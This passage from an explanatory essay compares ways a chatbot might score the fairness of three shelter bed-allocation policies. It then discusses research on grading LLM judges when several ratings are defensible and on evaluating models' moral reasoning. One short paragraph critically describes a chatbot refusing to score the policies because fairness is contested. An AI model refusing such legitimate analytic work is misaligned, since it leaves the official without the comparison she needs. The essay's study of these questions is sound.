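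The chatbot gives only scores, with 70 for risk first, 65 for the lottery and 48 for the queue. The official learns how the options rank and will probably choose risk first. She doesn't learn what the chatbot counted as fair, or whether the five-point lead would hold under different wording. Judging by Huang's results for moral dilemmas, two separately worded ratings might have to differ by about 28 points on this scale before the gap meant much.

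In a refusal, the chatbot answers that fairness depends on values and that it can't score the policies. The official learns, correctly, that the question is contested, but nothing about how the policies differ. If she has no time to investigate, the city will keep the queue.

**A hedged score.** The chatbot answers, "I'm not sure, and people disagree about fairness, but I'd say 70, 65 and 48." The official learns not to rely too much on the numbers, but she can't tell whether the doubt concerns the facts or the values, or which comparisons it affects. The hedge applies equally to all three scores, although the case against the queue may be much stronger than the case for risk first over the lottery.

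In a **qualified reply**, the chatbot states two standards and scores each policy under both. The need score is the percentage of beds that go to people at high risk. The equal-chance score is the less favored group's chance of getting a bed divided by the more favored group's, as a percentage. With the queue, 40% of high-risk people and 60% of the others get a bed, so its equal-chance score is 40 ÷ 60, or about 67%.

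| Policy | Need | Equal chance |
|---|---|---|
| Risk first | 100 | 0 |
| Lottery | 50 | 100 |
| Queue | 40 | 67 |

The order is risk first, lottery, queue under the need standard, and lottery, queue, risk first under the equal-chance standard. To show what would reverse the choice between the top two, the chatbot gives need a weight *w* between 0 and 1:

overall score = w × need + (1 − w) × equal chance

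If need has weight w, risk first scores 100w and the lottery scores 50w + 100(1 − w), which is 100 − 50w. The two are equal when 150w = 100, so risk first scores higher only if need gets more than two-thirds of the weight.

The bare scores of 70, 65 and 48 are what this formula gives with a weight of 70% on need. At 60%, the scores would be 60, 70 and 51, and the lottery would win. The official who saw only the bare scores had no way of knowing that such a small change in priorities would reverse them. (A real chatbot's bare scores might not come from any consistent weighting at all.)

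The qualified reply also shows that the queue scores below the lottery however the two standards are weighted, because it scores lower on both. This would still be true if the estimate of 40 beds were wrong and the true number were anywhere from 30 to 45. The queue would then score 30 to 45 for need and about 43 to 82 for equal chance, still below the lottery on both. A range makes sense here because the city could count who gets the beds.

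Even this reply leaves out waiting time, which neither standard counts. Someone who thinks that people who have waited longest deserve a bed could prefer the queue. An option that is worse on both standards isn't necessarily worse on every reasonable standard, so the chatbot should say that it chose these two. The two-thirds figure also depends on treating one point of need as comparable with one point of equal chance, and it would change if either were scored differently. Finally, the reply gives numbers to need and equal chance but not to the indignity of a medical screening at the door. This may lead the official to neglect the indignity, as people in the hotel experiment neglected whatever lacked a number.

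An official who already prefers risk first can pick a weight of 70%. But she would have to do it openly, and a critic could ask why need deserves more than twice the weight of equal chance.

### Grading replies when several are defensible

Developers usually grade a model's answer by comparing it with a single human verdict. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) describes a problem with this method when several ratings are defensible. Evaluators typically make each human rater choose one option, then merge the choices into a "gold label". This treats someone who rejects an option the same as someone who finds it acceptable but had to pick another.

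Suppose 100 people must answer yes or no to whether the risk-first policy is fair, and 60 say yes. This split could arise because 60 people would accept only "yes" and 40 only "no". It could also arise because 20 would accept only "yes", while the other 80 find both answers reasonable and pick at random. A model that answers "no" contradicts 60 people in the first case but only 20 in the second.

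Guerdan and colleagues describe this with the equation

O = F(Eθ)

Here θ is how common each set of acceptable answers is among the raters, E accounts for careless mistakes, F describes how people choose one answer from the set they accept, and O is the split of answers the evaluator sees. Under F, half of the 80 undecided people in the second group choose each answer, so 20 + 40 = 60 people answer "yes". An evaluator can't recover θ from O without knowing F and E.

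Their remedy is to ask raters to mark every answer they consider reasonable. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, the later version of the paper, tests this on 11 rating tasks with nine commercial models. Evaluators who relied on forced choices picked LLM judges that performed up to 31% worse than those picked with the fuller ratings. One cause is that people and models break ties differently, so a judge can match people's forced choices but differ from them on which answers are acceptable.

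The same method could measure spurious precision directly. Researchers could ask people to mark every fairness score from 0 to 100 that they would accept for the lottery. If most people accepted every score from 50 to 90, their judgments would not support choosing 65 over 66.

In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar argue more broadly against grading moral answers by agreement with one verdict. They surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that evaluate the moral competence of language models. Three-quarters compared models' judgments with a reference answer. Only 15% checked whether a verdict was reasonable even if it differed from the reference, and 19% tested steerability, or how well a model adopts a different moral outlook when a user asks.

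They argue, in part, that merging people's judgments can produce an incoherent ranking even when each person is consistent. Suppose one person ranks the three shelter policies in the order risk-first, lottery, queue. Another ranks them lottery, queue, risk-first, and a third, who cares about waiting time, ranks them queue, risk-first, lottery. Two of the three prefer risk-first to the lottery, two prefer the lottery to the queue, and two prefer the queue to risk-first. The majority's preferences form a circle, so no set of fairness scores could match them.

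Snoswell and colleagues would instead ask a model to be reasonable, as people in a diverse society can ask of one another. On their account, a reasonable agent reaches verdicts within an acceptable range, can justify them with adequate reasons, treats morally similar cases alike, and makes only reasonable mistakes. Someone still has to decide which verdicts are acceptable, and a panel of philosophers might decide differently from a panel of shelter residents. But it is easier to agree that turning people away for their religion is unacceptable than to agree on a fairness score for the lottery.

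Those four criteria don't rule out spurious precision. A chatbot that consistently scored the lottery 65.3 and gave sensible reasons could meet all of them. Steerability is a better test for a bare score. If the official asks the chatbot to consider only need, the risk-first policy should score highest, and if she asks it to consider only equal chances, the lottery should. A model that gives the same order both times isn't applying the standards it names. Snoswell and colleagues want steering to stay within common-sense limits, so a chatbot needn't score the policies by a standard that favors one religion.

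They also want a model's stated reasons to be the ones that actually support its verdict, which none of the 69 papers had checked. An evaluator could easily run a basic check on the shelter policies by changing one fact, so that 60 of the queue's beds, instead of 40, go to people at high risk. Under the need standard, the queue should then score 60 and overtake the lottery. If its score stayed near 40, the chatbot's stated standard would not be producing the number.
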